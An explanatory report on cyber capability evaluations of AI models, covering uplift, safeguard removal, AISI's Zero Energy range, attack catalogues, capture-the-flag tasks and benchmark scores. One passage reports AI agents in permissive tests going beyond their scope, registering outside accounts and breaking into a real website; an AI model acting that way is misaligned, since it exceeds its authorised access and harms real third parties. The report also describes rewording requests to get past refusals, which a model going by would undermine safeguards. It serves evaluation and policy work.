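# Evaluating whether AI systems can carry out or assist cyberattacks

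## What a cyber capability evaluation asks

A cyber capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can attack computer systems, either on its own or by helping a human attacker. Most of the systems tested are large language models, the general-purpose programs behind chatbots, which can now also run commands on a computer and act on the results. AI companies run these tests before releasing a model because the results affect how tightly they restrict it. Governments run them to learn early what capabilities attackers may soon have.

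The tests have changed along with the models. The first were multiple-choice questions about security, followed by puzzles from hacking competitions, according to *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, a short account by Irregular, a firm that builds tests for AI companies. By December 2026, evaluators were giving a model access to a whole simulated company network and letting it run unattended for a day or more.

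### An intrusion from start to finish

Imagine a firm that makes laboratory instruments, and a thief who wants the designs for next year's product. The thief begins by finding out what the firm has: the names of its staff, the machines that answer over the internet, the software those machines run. One of them, a server for exchanging large files with customers, runs software that contains a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Here the flaw lets a stranger run commands without a password. (Hardware and configuration can have vulnerabilities too. An administrator who leaves a factory password in place has created one.)

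An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability. In this case, the software's maker published a patch months ago and the firm never installed it, so a working exploit may already be circulating. If the maker did not know about the flaw, it would be a zero-day, and the firm would have no patch to install.

The file server is the thief's attack vector, the route by which an attacker reaches and affects a system. A convincing email to the accounts department or a password stolen from an employee might also have worked, and using the password would not have required a software flaw.

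The thief has broken into the file server, but it holds no designs, and the account the thief controls on it can do very little. So the thief secures a way back in, gains administrator privileges, collects passwords and uses them to log in to other machines until one of them turns out to hold the designs. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by the consultancy Booz Allen, lists the usual names for the stages of an attack: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement (from machine to machine) and objective. The whole sequence is called an attack chain, or "kill chain" in much of the literature. The stages require different skills, and failure at one can end the attack, so a model that is very good at finding software flaws may still be unable to steal anything.

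### Capability, uplift, safeguarded behaviour and risk

News of a test result often runs four different questions together.

Capability is what the model can do unaided, given tools, a goal and enough time. Uplift is how much the model adds to a person's success rate, measured by comparing people who have it with similar people who don't. The people without it still have search engines and ordinary hacking tools, so a model that only repeats what a search would find has an uplift near zero. Measuring uplift properly takes a trial with human participants. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) sensibly separates help to a user from autonomous attack, but it uses security puzzles instead of a trial to measure that help, and describes the result as "a precise measurement" of what a user gains. That description is too strong, because puzzles show what the model can offer,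 and only a test with novices can show how much of that they are able to use.

Safeguarded behaviour is what the model does with the developer's protections switched on. These include training to refuse certain requests, separate programs called classifiers that screen requests and answers, and monitoring of accounts. A model can become more capable of attacks while its safeguarded behaviour improves. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to talk a model into forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. But with the safeguards off, Astra is a much stronger attacker than Sol. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that Astra took over a simulated company network that Sol failed to take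 over in any attempt.

Risk is how much harm would follow in the world, and how likely it is. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that capability figures cannot settle this, since attackers must also choose to adopt the tool and gain something by it. Its own case study looked at models as assistants for security tasks, found them very willing and moderately accurate, and put the risk at only moderate. (Those were the models of early 2025, so the verdict has aged. The argument does not depend on it.)

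How much AI helps also depends on who the attacker is. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, CSIS intern Carter Musheno compares a harmful outcome to a gate at some height. Each actor already has part of a ladder, built from money, expertise and access, and AI adds rungs. The same few rungs may bring a criminal group up to the gate but leave a novice well short of it, while a state's intelligence service may already have had them for years.

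A hypothetical example shows how much the answers can differ. A model working alone with its safeguards off takes over a simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs, which is its capability. In a trial on the same network, 1 in 20 novices succeeds without the model and 8 in 20 succeed with it, an uplift of 35 percentage points. Novices using the model do worse than the model alone because they keep interrupting it. Professional intruders go from 16 in 20 to 17 in 20, an uplift of 5 points.

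A model with its safeguards on might refuse 95 of every 100 requests for help with an attack. If each rewording of a request had an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who tried twenty of them would have about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one answer. One answer is still far from a complete attack, and the developer may have closed the account by then.

Besides these figures, the risk depends on who can use the model and what they might attack. The harm could be slight if only vetted companies can use the model and the likely targets have alert security teams. If the developer instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can run and alter it, so the refusal rate no longer matters much. The risk then depends on how many real networks resemble the simulated one and how many people want to break into them.

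### The parts of an evaluation

Zero Energy, the network that Astra took over, is a convenient case to examine because AISI published the results in December 2026 with an unusually long list of caveats.

An evaluator starts by specifying the threat, including who attacks, what they are after and how they attack. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, advises companies to write scenarios that name the actor, the vulnerabilities, the stages of the attack and the likely damage. Evaluators can also start from real incidents. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) began with over 12,000 cases of AI involvement in cyber incidents, drew seven typical attack chains from them and looked for the stages that AI was most likely to disrupt. In the threat behind Zero Energy, someone with no login takes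 over the research systems of a well-protected company.

Evaluators can't let a model attack a real company, so they need a task that represents the threat. Zero Energy's task was to recover the hash, a scrambled form, of the password to the main administrator account on the research systems, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A major advantage of this target is that a computer can check it. But it is narrow, because a real thief would want to steal the research itself without being noticed.

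The next part of the evaluation is its environment, a simulated network that evaluators call a cyber range. AISI built this one with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on cyber defence, helped review the design. It has three separately administered groups of Windows machines, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection against suspicious activity. It has no planted path, meaning a route to compromise that the designers built in on purpose. But it also has no everyday users, no cloud services and no security team monitoring it.

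A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, repeatedly running the commands it proposes and returning the output. A model that acts through tools is called an agent. In Zero Energy, the agents worked from a machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with security-testing tools, and had a network connection but no passwords. The choice of scaffold can change a score considerably. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gain from the best outside scaffolds at almost 40% on a standard set of software-engineering problems in late 2024, though the gain later shrank.

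The agent also needs a budget, which evaluators usually express in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer of the two successful models, used 73.1 million tokens in its median run on Zero Energy, which took 15.4 hours and cost $168. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would probably have recorded repeated failures.

An evaluation also needs a scoring rule. Zero Energy is pass or fail, depending on whether the agent recovers the hash. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra recovered it in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. AISI gave partial credit on an earlier range called The Last Ones, dividing the attack into 32 steps and reporting the average number each model completed with up to 100 million tokens per run. Partial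 credit distinguishes a model that stalls near the end from one that never gets in, but it is harder to award on a network without a planted path because nobody has listed the steps.

The Zero Energy results are hard to interpret because a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The runs are therefore evidence about an intruder who is already partly inside, with little bearing on initial access. AISI still described the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That seems fair as a description of capability under the test's conditions, because a better scaffold or a larger budget could only have helped. It would be wrong to apply the phrase to success against a real company, since the head start and the missing security team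 both favoured the models.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test does not prove that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, Help Net Security reports. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees.

### Why evaluators switch the safeguards off

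AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, as is common practice. The most obvious reason is that a model that refuses to attack a network scores zero, the same as a model that doesn't know how.

Safeguards are also less permanent than capabilities. AISI found weaknesses in the safeguards of every system it tested, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that further training on harmful material can undo a model's training to refuse. A developer has to test the model without safeguards to learn what they must block, or what a determined attacker could do after getting round them.

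*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) defines a pre-mitigation model as one with no safety measures applied, which refuses nothing. Developers often train for usefulness and refusal together, so they may have to make a separate "helpful-only" version for the test. The paper rightly recommends reporting scores both with and without safeguards. The score without them shows what the model could do, while the score with them shows what an ordinary user is likely to get, and a reader who has only one can easily mistake it for the other.

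Testing this way is itself risky. AISI's *Incident Report* describes "deliberately permissive conditions", with some safety filters off and the open internet available, so that the agents have what a human attacker would have. In July 2026, agents working under these conditions went beyond the scope of the test. According to OpenAI (2026), their instructions listed the simulated networks they could attack but contained no rules for using the internet. AISI found 19 such events, two involving GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another company's models. GPT-5.6 Sol's actions included registering accounts with outside services while it looked for a way into the simulated networks.

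The same month, Irregular ran a test that was supposed to have no internet connection but was connected by mistake. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real site.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Zero Energy ran without internet access, which is safer but denies the agent the tools and documentation that a real attacker would download.

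### Who runs the tests

Developers have the fullest access to their models. They hold the weights, can produce versions without safeguards, and can test during training. But they also want to sell the models, and most have published frameworks that promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of ability, called capability thresholds. A developer that rates its own model as highly capable therefore gives itself more work and may delay the launch.

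AISI was founded in 2023 and sells nothing. Its stated mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks. It often gets access to models before launch and can draw on the NCSC's expertise. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

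CAISI is also the industry's main point of contact in the US government, and its agreements are meant to inform officials about both the dangers of AI and international competition in it. CAISI and the UK AISI sometimes work together, as in July 2026 on NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers an open-weight model.

Outside testers get access to unreleased models largely at the developers' discretion. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the company's arrangements with both institutes as voluntary. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House's framework for testing hacking ability, completed in August 2026, is also voluntary. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, says of developers in Axios' *The people testing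 AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that "you have to stay on their good side." Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model where they used to get weeks. Researchers often share one connection with other testers and soon hit its usage limits. Testers working under these limits can miss a capability because they run out of time.

Commercial evaluators such as Irregular are even closer to the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic use Irregular's tests, and the firm has an interest in keeping them as partners. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* thanks OpenAI for its commitment to testing. It also reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and concludes that offensive use of the model "could pose meaningful risk to real-world systems". The relationship did not stop Irregular from publishing an uncomfortable finding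 in this case, but outsiders can't know what it would have published in other circumstances.

Academic groups mostly work without early access. They test models that anyone can rent or download, usually after release, and with the developer's safeguards in place unless the weights are public. But they are free to publish their tasks, methods and results, including results a company would rather not see published. Developers depend on this work more than their announcements suggest. For example, the Frontier Model Forum's list of benchmarks includes Cybench, a set of hacking-competition puzzles from Stanford University, and notes that Amazon, Anthropic and Meta all cite it. Academics need publications, which probably encourages them to build new tests rather than maintain old ones. Once a test is public, its answers can end up in the next model's training data.

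## Why the number of attack routes makes testing hard

There are far more attacks than any cyber evaluation can include, so whoever builds one has to choose among them. Three detailed catalogues compiled by security specialists, ATT&CK, CWE and CVE, appear throughout the literature on AI testing, and they list quite different things.

### Catalogues of attacks and flaws

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, compiles ATT&CK, a catalogue of what attackers have done in real intrusions. The catalogue lists tactics, which are an attacker's goals at a given moment, such as getting in or carrying data out, and techniques, which are ways of reaching those goals. Sending an employee a malicious attachment is one technique for getting in. The part covering company networks had 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 more specific sub-techniques in October 2026, according to MITRE's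 *Updates* (2026). Phones have a separate part with another 78 techniques, and so do industrial control systems, the computers that run machinery in places like water plants.

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), also from MITRE, lists the kinds of mistake that produce vulnerabilities. A typical entry is the stack-based buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a region of memory than the region can hold. Version 5.0 includes 956 weaknesses, some of them in chip design, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

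Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a register of individual flaws in individual products. The product's maker or a security research group usually assigns each flaw a number. The monthly counts in *Cyber vulnerabilities*, a dataset from Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, add up to 47,801 new records in 2025 and 100,928 from January to 21 November 2026. October 2026 alone had 17,004, more than all of 2020. The running total is less certain. NIST's *Vulnerabilities* gives a figure of 329,782 for the US government's database, but that count predates most of the 2026 surge.

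None of these numbers is a count of separate ways into a network. CWE's entries nest on four levels, from very abstract to language-specific, according to MITRE's *2025 key insights* (2025). One programming error can therefore fall under several entries. ATT&CK's categories also change. In April 2026, MITRE split the tactic "Defense Evasion" into "Stealth" and "Defense Impairment", according to that month's edition of its *Updates* (2026). The split increased the number of tactics without adding any new attacker behavior.

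CVE counts depend heavily on who is reporting. The Linux project began issuing its own CVE numbers in 2024 and soon assigned thousands to bug fixes. The jump in 2026 followed Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company said could find vulnerabilities by itself. Epoch AI (2026) thinks that easier discovery almost certainly explains part of the rise, but that more people may also have been looking for vulnerabilities. Any one company also runs only a small fraction of the listed products. Even so, there are hundreds of distinct attack techniques, and a test with fifty tasks can't cover them all.

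### Two meanings of "attack vector"

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, uses "attack vector" in a much narrower sense than the route into a system. It means how close the attacker must be to the flawed component, and it has only four values: Network, Adjacent (on the same local network), Local and Physical.

CVE-2026-47912, a flaw in Adobe's Acrobat Reader from June 2026, allows a malicious document to run an attacker's code when the victim opens it. Most people would call the attack vector email, because an attacker on another continent would send the document as an attachment. In ATT&CK, the email would be classified under initial access. The underlying mistake is a CWE type called "use after free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. In CVSS, however, the attack vector for such a flaw is Local, because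 the flawed code doesn't accept network connections and does nothing until someone on the machine opens the file. NIST's *NVD Dashboard* lists the flaw at 7.8, or "high", which is the score the CVSS 3.1 formula gives a Local flaw of this kind. A Network rating would have raised it to 8.8. A reader who thinks "Local" means the attacker has to be in the building would badly misjudge the danger.

The Attack Complexity rating is just as easy to misread. It is either Low or High, and in version 3.1 it depends on whether success requires conditions outside the attacker's control, such as two operations happening to coincide. The Acrobat flaw's score of 7.8 implies Low. The dashboard also lists a use-after-free flaw in the core of Windows that lets someone with an ordinary login gain higher privileges. Its score of 7.0 implies High, since the formula would give 7.8 if the complexity were Low. Neither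 rating measures how much skill it takes to find the flaw or write the exploit, and a specialist might need months to discover a flaw rated Low.

A stolen password has no CVSS score, because an attacker who uses it isn't exploiting a flaw in a product. An evaluator who picks tasks only from lists of known vulnerabilities will therefore leave out intrusions that don't rely on such flaws.

### The coverage argument

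The variety of routes gives rise to an argument that a model's failure on a test proves very little:

1. There are many routes, and they require different knowledge. Fooling an accounts clerk takes research and convincing prose, while exploiting the Acrobat flaw takes a detailed understanding of how programs use memory.
2. Skill on one route need not predict skill on another.
3. Any test contains only a sample of the routes.
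4. An attacker needs only one route that works, and is free to choose it.
5. So a model that fails the test may still be capable of an attack that the test left out.

Some test designers have tried to make the sample representative. An early attempt was 3CB (Anurin and colleagues, 2024), which has 15 challenges aligned to ATT&CK. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o had a 73% success rate on it. That is a high score for a model of its time, but even if every challenge tested a different technique, 15 challenges would cover less than 7% of the 227 techniques now listed for company networks. CyberModelArena, a newer benchmark from the security company Wiz, divides an attack from start to finish into five categories, according to *SecRespond* (2026). It also pairs different agent designs with different models, which helps show whether a poor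 result comes from the model or the scaffold. But dividing attacks into five categories doesn't solve the sampling problem either.

A test that tries only a few routes can be misleading. Suppose a network offers 20 routes and a model has a 10% chance of success on each, independently of the others. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. A test that tries five of these routes once each has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of recording only failures. Even then, the chance that at least one of the other 15 routes works is 79%.

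The evaluator doesn't know the 10% and has to estimate it from results. Even 50 failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 5.8% per route at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who tries 20 routes has a 70% chance that at least one works. But a single valid success is enough to show that the model can manage that route under the test's conditions.

However, the 88% is the chance of getting through only one stage, and an attack has several. If there are five stages with 20 such routes each, the chance of completing all five is about 52%. If one of those stages has only two routes, the chance of getting through it falls to 19%, and the chance of completing the whole attack falls to 11%. A tester with a limited budget would learn most from studying that stage.

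### Objections to the argument

The routes are not independent, although the arithmetic treats them as if they were. One reason is that the same model attempts all of them. When Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.0 Flash for *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, the model often got command syntax wrong, invented parameters or got stuck in a loop of minor variations. A model that makes these errors will fail on many routes for the same reason.

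To see how much this matters, suppose that an evaluator can't tell whether a model is competent, with a 19% chance on each route, or clumsy, with a 1% chance, and thinks the two equally likely. The average is still 10%. But the chance that at least one of 20 routes works falls from 88% to 58%. Five failures in a test also count for more, since they make it likelier that the model is the clumsy kind: the chance of success somewhere in the other 15 routes is then 36%, compared with 79% under independence. (If the routes were so closely linked that either all of them worked or none did, one test would settle the matter.)

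Defenders also make the attempts dependent on one another, because each failure may alert a security team, which can then shut the attacker out long before the twentieth try. The 88% therefore illustrates how small chances add up, but it would be a poor estimate for any real network.

Another objection is that real intruders mostly use a few common routes, so a short test could cover most of what happens. The figures for software flaws support this. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and SOCRadar's *CVE trends September 2026* (2026) counts 680 additions in 36 months. Epoch AI's figures show more than 150,000 new CVE records over roughly the same period. Fewer than one in 200 made it into the catalogue, and even that overstates the share, because some of the 680 were older flaws. The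 forecaster jgamblin's *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) separates the total from "actionable" flaws, meaning those that are in CISA's catalogue or have a predicted chance of exploitation above 10%. CISA's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) announces the latest edition of an annual list of the types of weakness that matter most to attackers.

This is a good reason to test the common routes first, and testing only those may be enough to estimate AI's effect on everyday crime. But past intrusions reflect which routes were worth a human attacker's time. If a model reduces the work an obscure route takes, attackers have a reason to start using it. Some of the most damaging attacks also used rare routes. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, relied on zero-days.

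A handful of tests may not be able to stand in for the rest, because general-purpose models don't necessarily get better at everything together. Irregular's Atomic Challenges are 22 short, well-defined tasks in three areas: attacking simulated networks, finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and evasion, which means acting without being caught by security software. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, average success rose from 94% to 100% on network attack and from 85% to 100% on vulnerability research and exploitation, but only from 51% to 52% on evasion.

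So two skills improved together and reached the top of the scale, while evasion hardly changed. Astra solved 20 of the 22 challenges at least once. Since it never failed in the other two areas, the two it never solved must have been evasion tasks. This is a small set, and Irregular doesn't explain why evasion lagged. A score of 100% also can't show further progress.

Still, the result suggests that evaluators can't reliably infer one skill from another. An estimate of Astra's evasion skill based on its perfect scores elsewhere would have been far too high. Skills do tend to rise together to some degree, as one would expect when they all require the same model to write code, plan and run commands. Astra also beat Sol on Irregular's two harder test suites, for example. But the degree varies, and evaluators can only find the exceptions by testing for them.

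Despite these objections, a failed test still doesn't establish that a model is incapable. The objections do show that a well-chosen sample of attack routes can be much more informative than a random one of the same size, which leaves the question of how to choose it.

### Choosing tests from scenarios

One method is threat modelling, which starts with a harm and works backwards to the abilities an attacker would need. The Frontier Model Forum recommends beginning with the worst outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure. Companies can identify possible outcomes by studying past disasters like NotPetya, malware that caused enormous damage to businesses in 2017, or by consulting specialists and holding workshops. They then write down their assumptions, including what skills and tools the attacker already has and which targets are in scope. Next they trace the attack stage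 by stage, often using ATT&CK, and look for bottlenecks, the points where the attacker would struggle without AI. Tests are most useful at these points.

Suppose the concern is that a small criminal group could close a region's hospitals with ransomware. The group can buy stolen passwords and rent ransomware from other criminals, but it has never found its way through a large network. Tests of phishing or malware writing would reveal little about this threat, because the group can already pay for what those skills produce. A better test would give the model one ordinary login to a simulated hospital network and measure how far it gets. If the attacker were instead an intelligence service with plenty of skilled staff, that test might be nearly worthless, and measuring how quickly the model finds zero-days would be more useful.

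The Forum lists several tasks that deserve attention because they are common bottlenecks: planning an attack, discovering a new zero-day exploit, developing complex malware, escalating privileges, and attacking a hardened target without human help. It also thinks no single evaluation is likely to settle whether a model has become dangerous, and advises companies to combine several kinds of evidence.

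Scenarios are a very useful starting point because they can include attacks nobody has carried out yet, but a route that the people writing them don't think of won't be tested. There is also a gap between a scenario and the test that eventually represents it. The Forum gives SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can repair bugs in ordinary software, as an example of a benchmark that companies might link to a threat. A model that does well on it is probably a good programmer, and good programmers may make better attackers, but that is a long way from showing that a particular attack is feasible. A conclusion that rests on such a test can be weak even if the scenario is excellent.

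### Choosing tests from observed attacks

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework started from what attackers had already tried. It drew on 12,000 cases of attempted misuse, including activity on Google's Gemini models by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. Attackers often made mundane requests, such as help with researching published vulnerabilities, making fraudulent business emails more persuasive, or picking out sensitive documents from a large store. The cases show where attackers hoped AI would be useful, but not necessarily where it worked, and they don't cover what attackers did with tools that Google doesn't monitor.

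The researchers combined this material with records of major incidents and chose seven types of attack that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. These were phishing, malware, denial of service (flooding a system until it stops responding), man-in-the-middle attacks (intercepting traffic between two parties), SQL injection (inserting commands into a website's database queries), cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in a web page) and zero-day attacks. These types overlap. A phishing email might deliver malware that uses a zero-day, and so belong to three types at once. The list is therefore more useful as a checklist than as a way of dividing up the field.

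The framework links these types to the choice of tests by looking at the resources that attacks require. Advanced attacks have been rare partly because some of their stages take a great deal of time, expertise or effort. Finding a zero-day, for example, can take an expert months. If AI does part of that work, more people can carry out the attack. The framework therefore proposes to track the resources needed for a "basket" of typical attacks, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the prices of a basket of household goods. For each attack, the evaluator identifies the most demanding stages and measures how far a model reduces the time, expertise or effort they require.

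To find the expensive stages, the researchers asked ten of Google's offensive-security experts about 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, NotPetya and the 2021 ransomware attack on Ireland's health service. The experts estimated how many days each stage would take a typical Google security expert working without AI, and what equipment would cost. The researchers converted the days to money at $500,000 a year and called any stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

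| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization (preparing the malware or exploit) | 9 | 35.9% |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Actions on objectives (theft or destruction) | 5 | 17.6% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Command and control (directing the malware from outside) | 3 | 6.4% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |

By this estimate, a model that did all the weaponization for free would cut the cost of a typical attack by about 36%, while one that took over installation would cut it by only 3%. These estimates are a sensible basis for setting priorities, but they are uncertain. Only one expert made the initial estimate for six of the attacks. The final stage's share of the cost also depends heavily on the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, and drops to 11% without it.

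A more serious problem is that the survey considered only famous attacks, most of which succeeded. If a stage regularly stops attackers, the attacks it stopped will not be on the list. The costs are also those of a professional at Google, so they are a poor guide to what a novice would face. A novice may be unable to complete even a low-cost stage at all. The hospital criminals in the earlier example would be stuck on a step that a Google expert might finish in an afternoon.

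Google DeepMind took 50 challenges from the unpublished library of Pattern Labs (now Irregular). They covered finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, evasion, and attacks on simulated networks. In each challenge, the model had to recover a hidden string of text using at most 30 commands. Phishing was one of the seven attack types, but the challenges included nobody to deceive, so the results provide almost no evidence of how well the model could trick a person.

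Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges. It solved both trivial ones, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on operational security (avoiding discovery and identification), 30% on malware development, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages fit 6 of 15, 3 of 10, 1 of 9 and 1 of 16, which add up to 11 of 50. If these counts are right, the two lowest rates each rest on a single solved challenge. The researchers suspected that operational security scored highest because its tasks required fewer long sequences of perfectly typed commands, so the gap between skills may partly reflect the format of the challenges.

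They concluded that the model couldn't give attackers a breakthrough, and that AI at the time mainly offered them speed and scale. This was a fair judgement of a small, fast model from early 2025 that was limited to 30 commands, but it has no bearing on what models can do now. The cost argument also remained largely untested, because the experiment measured how often the model succeeded, not how much money or time it would have saved attackers.

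In the 2025 results, Gemini did best at avoiding detection and worst at exploiting vulnerabilities. On Irregular's Atomic Challenges in 2026, GPT-6 Astra did the reverse, with a perfect score on exploitation and about half marks on evasion. The models came from different companies and the tasks differed, so this doesn't prove that the pattern of skills changed over time. But an evaluator who had used the 2025 results to decide which skill could safely go untested would probably have dropped exploitation, and so missed Astra's ability at it.

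## Tests of single skills

The simplest way to test one of an attacker's skills is to leave out the rest of the attack. Evaluators use question sets to test what a model knows, and capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges, which are security puzzles solved by recovering a hidden string. They also have the model reproduce, exploit or repair documented vulnerabilities in real software.

### Question sets

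A question set is an exam of a few hundred questions, typically with four possible answers each, and the evaluator counts how many the model gets right. A question might show four lines from a server's log and ask which one suggests that someone is guessing passwords. The model needs no tools and has no machine to attack, and a computer can mark the whole exam in seconds.

Part of a multiple-choice score is luck. On a four-option test, a model that knows 60 answers out of 100 and guesses the other 40 will get about 70 right. A bigger problem is that recognising a correct answer is much easier than carrying out an attack. OCCULT (2025), a set of tests from MITRE, includes a multiple-choice exam on offensive operations, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 got more than 90% of it right. When CAISI gave DeepSeek-R1 the hacking-competition puzzles in Cybench, the model solved only 16.7% of them.

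A low score is more informative than a high one, because a model that doesn't know what a password hash is probably can't crack one. Question sets can therefore help rule out weak models, but they can't show that a strong model is dangerous.

### Capture-the-flag challenges

Human hackers compete on capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges. Evaluators borrowed the format because it requires the model to carry out a task, and a computer can still grade the result.

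A challenge might be built around a fictional bakery. The agent gets the address of the bakery's website, an ordinary customer's login, and one sentence of instructions stating that the baker has hidden a secret recipe in the order system. The agent orders a loaf and receives a receipt at a web address ending in 1042. It changes the number to 1041 and sees a stranger's receipt, because the site checks that visitors have logged in but not that the receipt belongs to them. The agent then writes a few lines of code to fetch all the receipts and finds the text "FLAG-sourdough-58c1" in number 7. The challenge ends when the agent submits this text and the grader compares it with the stored answer.

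This is solid evidence that the agent can notice a missing permission check, test a guess about it and write working code. It could not have guessed the flag, so it must have found the flaw, unless somebody had published the solution.

But the evaluator had already chosen the target and promised that there was something to find. A thief targeting a real bakery chain would see a shop, a payroll system, a supplier portal and a few hundred employees with email accounts, and most of the oddities would lead nowhere. The agent never had to decide which lead to follow or when to give up on one. It also lost no marks for requesting about a thousand receipts in a few seconds, which any administrator watching the logs would have noticed.

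Real challenges are much harder than this one. Cybench contains 40 professional-level tasks from four competitions, chosen to be recent as of 2024 and to span a wide range of difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The usual score, called pass@1, is the average success rate on a single attempt without hints. DeepSeek-R1, a good open model for early 2025, scored 16.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, scored 73.5% in CAISI's tests. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had come so close to the maximum that Epoch AI considers the benchmark essentially saturated.

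OpenAI draws its own set from publicly available challenges. It used to report results at high-school, collegiate and professional levels, which an in-house expert assigned, but now uses only the professional challenges. Their solutions must chain at least two exploitation steps and must not copy textbook examples. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) says the company makes 16 attempts at each challenge and reports pass@12, which is roughly the chance that at least one of 12 attempts succeeds.

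Pass@12 is a generous measure because a model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in 12 (1 − 0.8¹²). It reasonably represents an attacker who can keep trying without penalty, but it makes an unreliable model look much like a reliable one. OpenAI uses pass@1 instead for tests on web applications, partly because defenders look for repeated attempts.

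### AISI's narrow suite

AISI has published the longest record of scores on tests like these. Its "narrow" suite had 96 tasks by mid-2026. The tasks cover finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), attacking web applications and breaking weak encryption. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts the tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them, and uses 70 of them for comparisons over time.

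| Level | Who could typically solve the task | Tasks among the 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with a technical background but little security experience, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with about 1–3 years in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with more than 10 years | 8 |

In late 2023, the best models completed fewer than 9% of apprentice tasks. In 2025 they completed about 50%, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview passed 85%, according to UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* These figures are broadly right, but the definition of an apprentice task may have changed slightly. In its trends report, AISI described apprentice tasks as needing less than a year of experience, not one to three.

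Progress on expert tasks was even faster. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. A year later, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts. It had five attempts at each task and could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt.

Mythos Preview scored lower in AISI's next comparison. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports 68.6% for Mythos Preview on expert tasks and 71.4% for GPT-5.5, a model OpenAI released in April 2026. OpenAI's system card, published about a week earlier, gives AISI's result for GPT-5.5 as 66.7%, the second-highest of any model. The revised scores put GPT-5.5 ahead of Mythos Preview.

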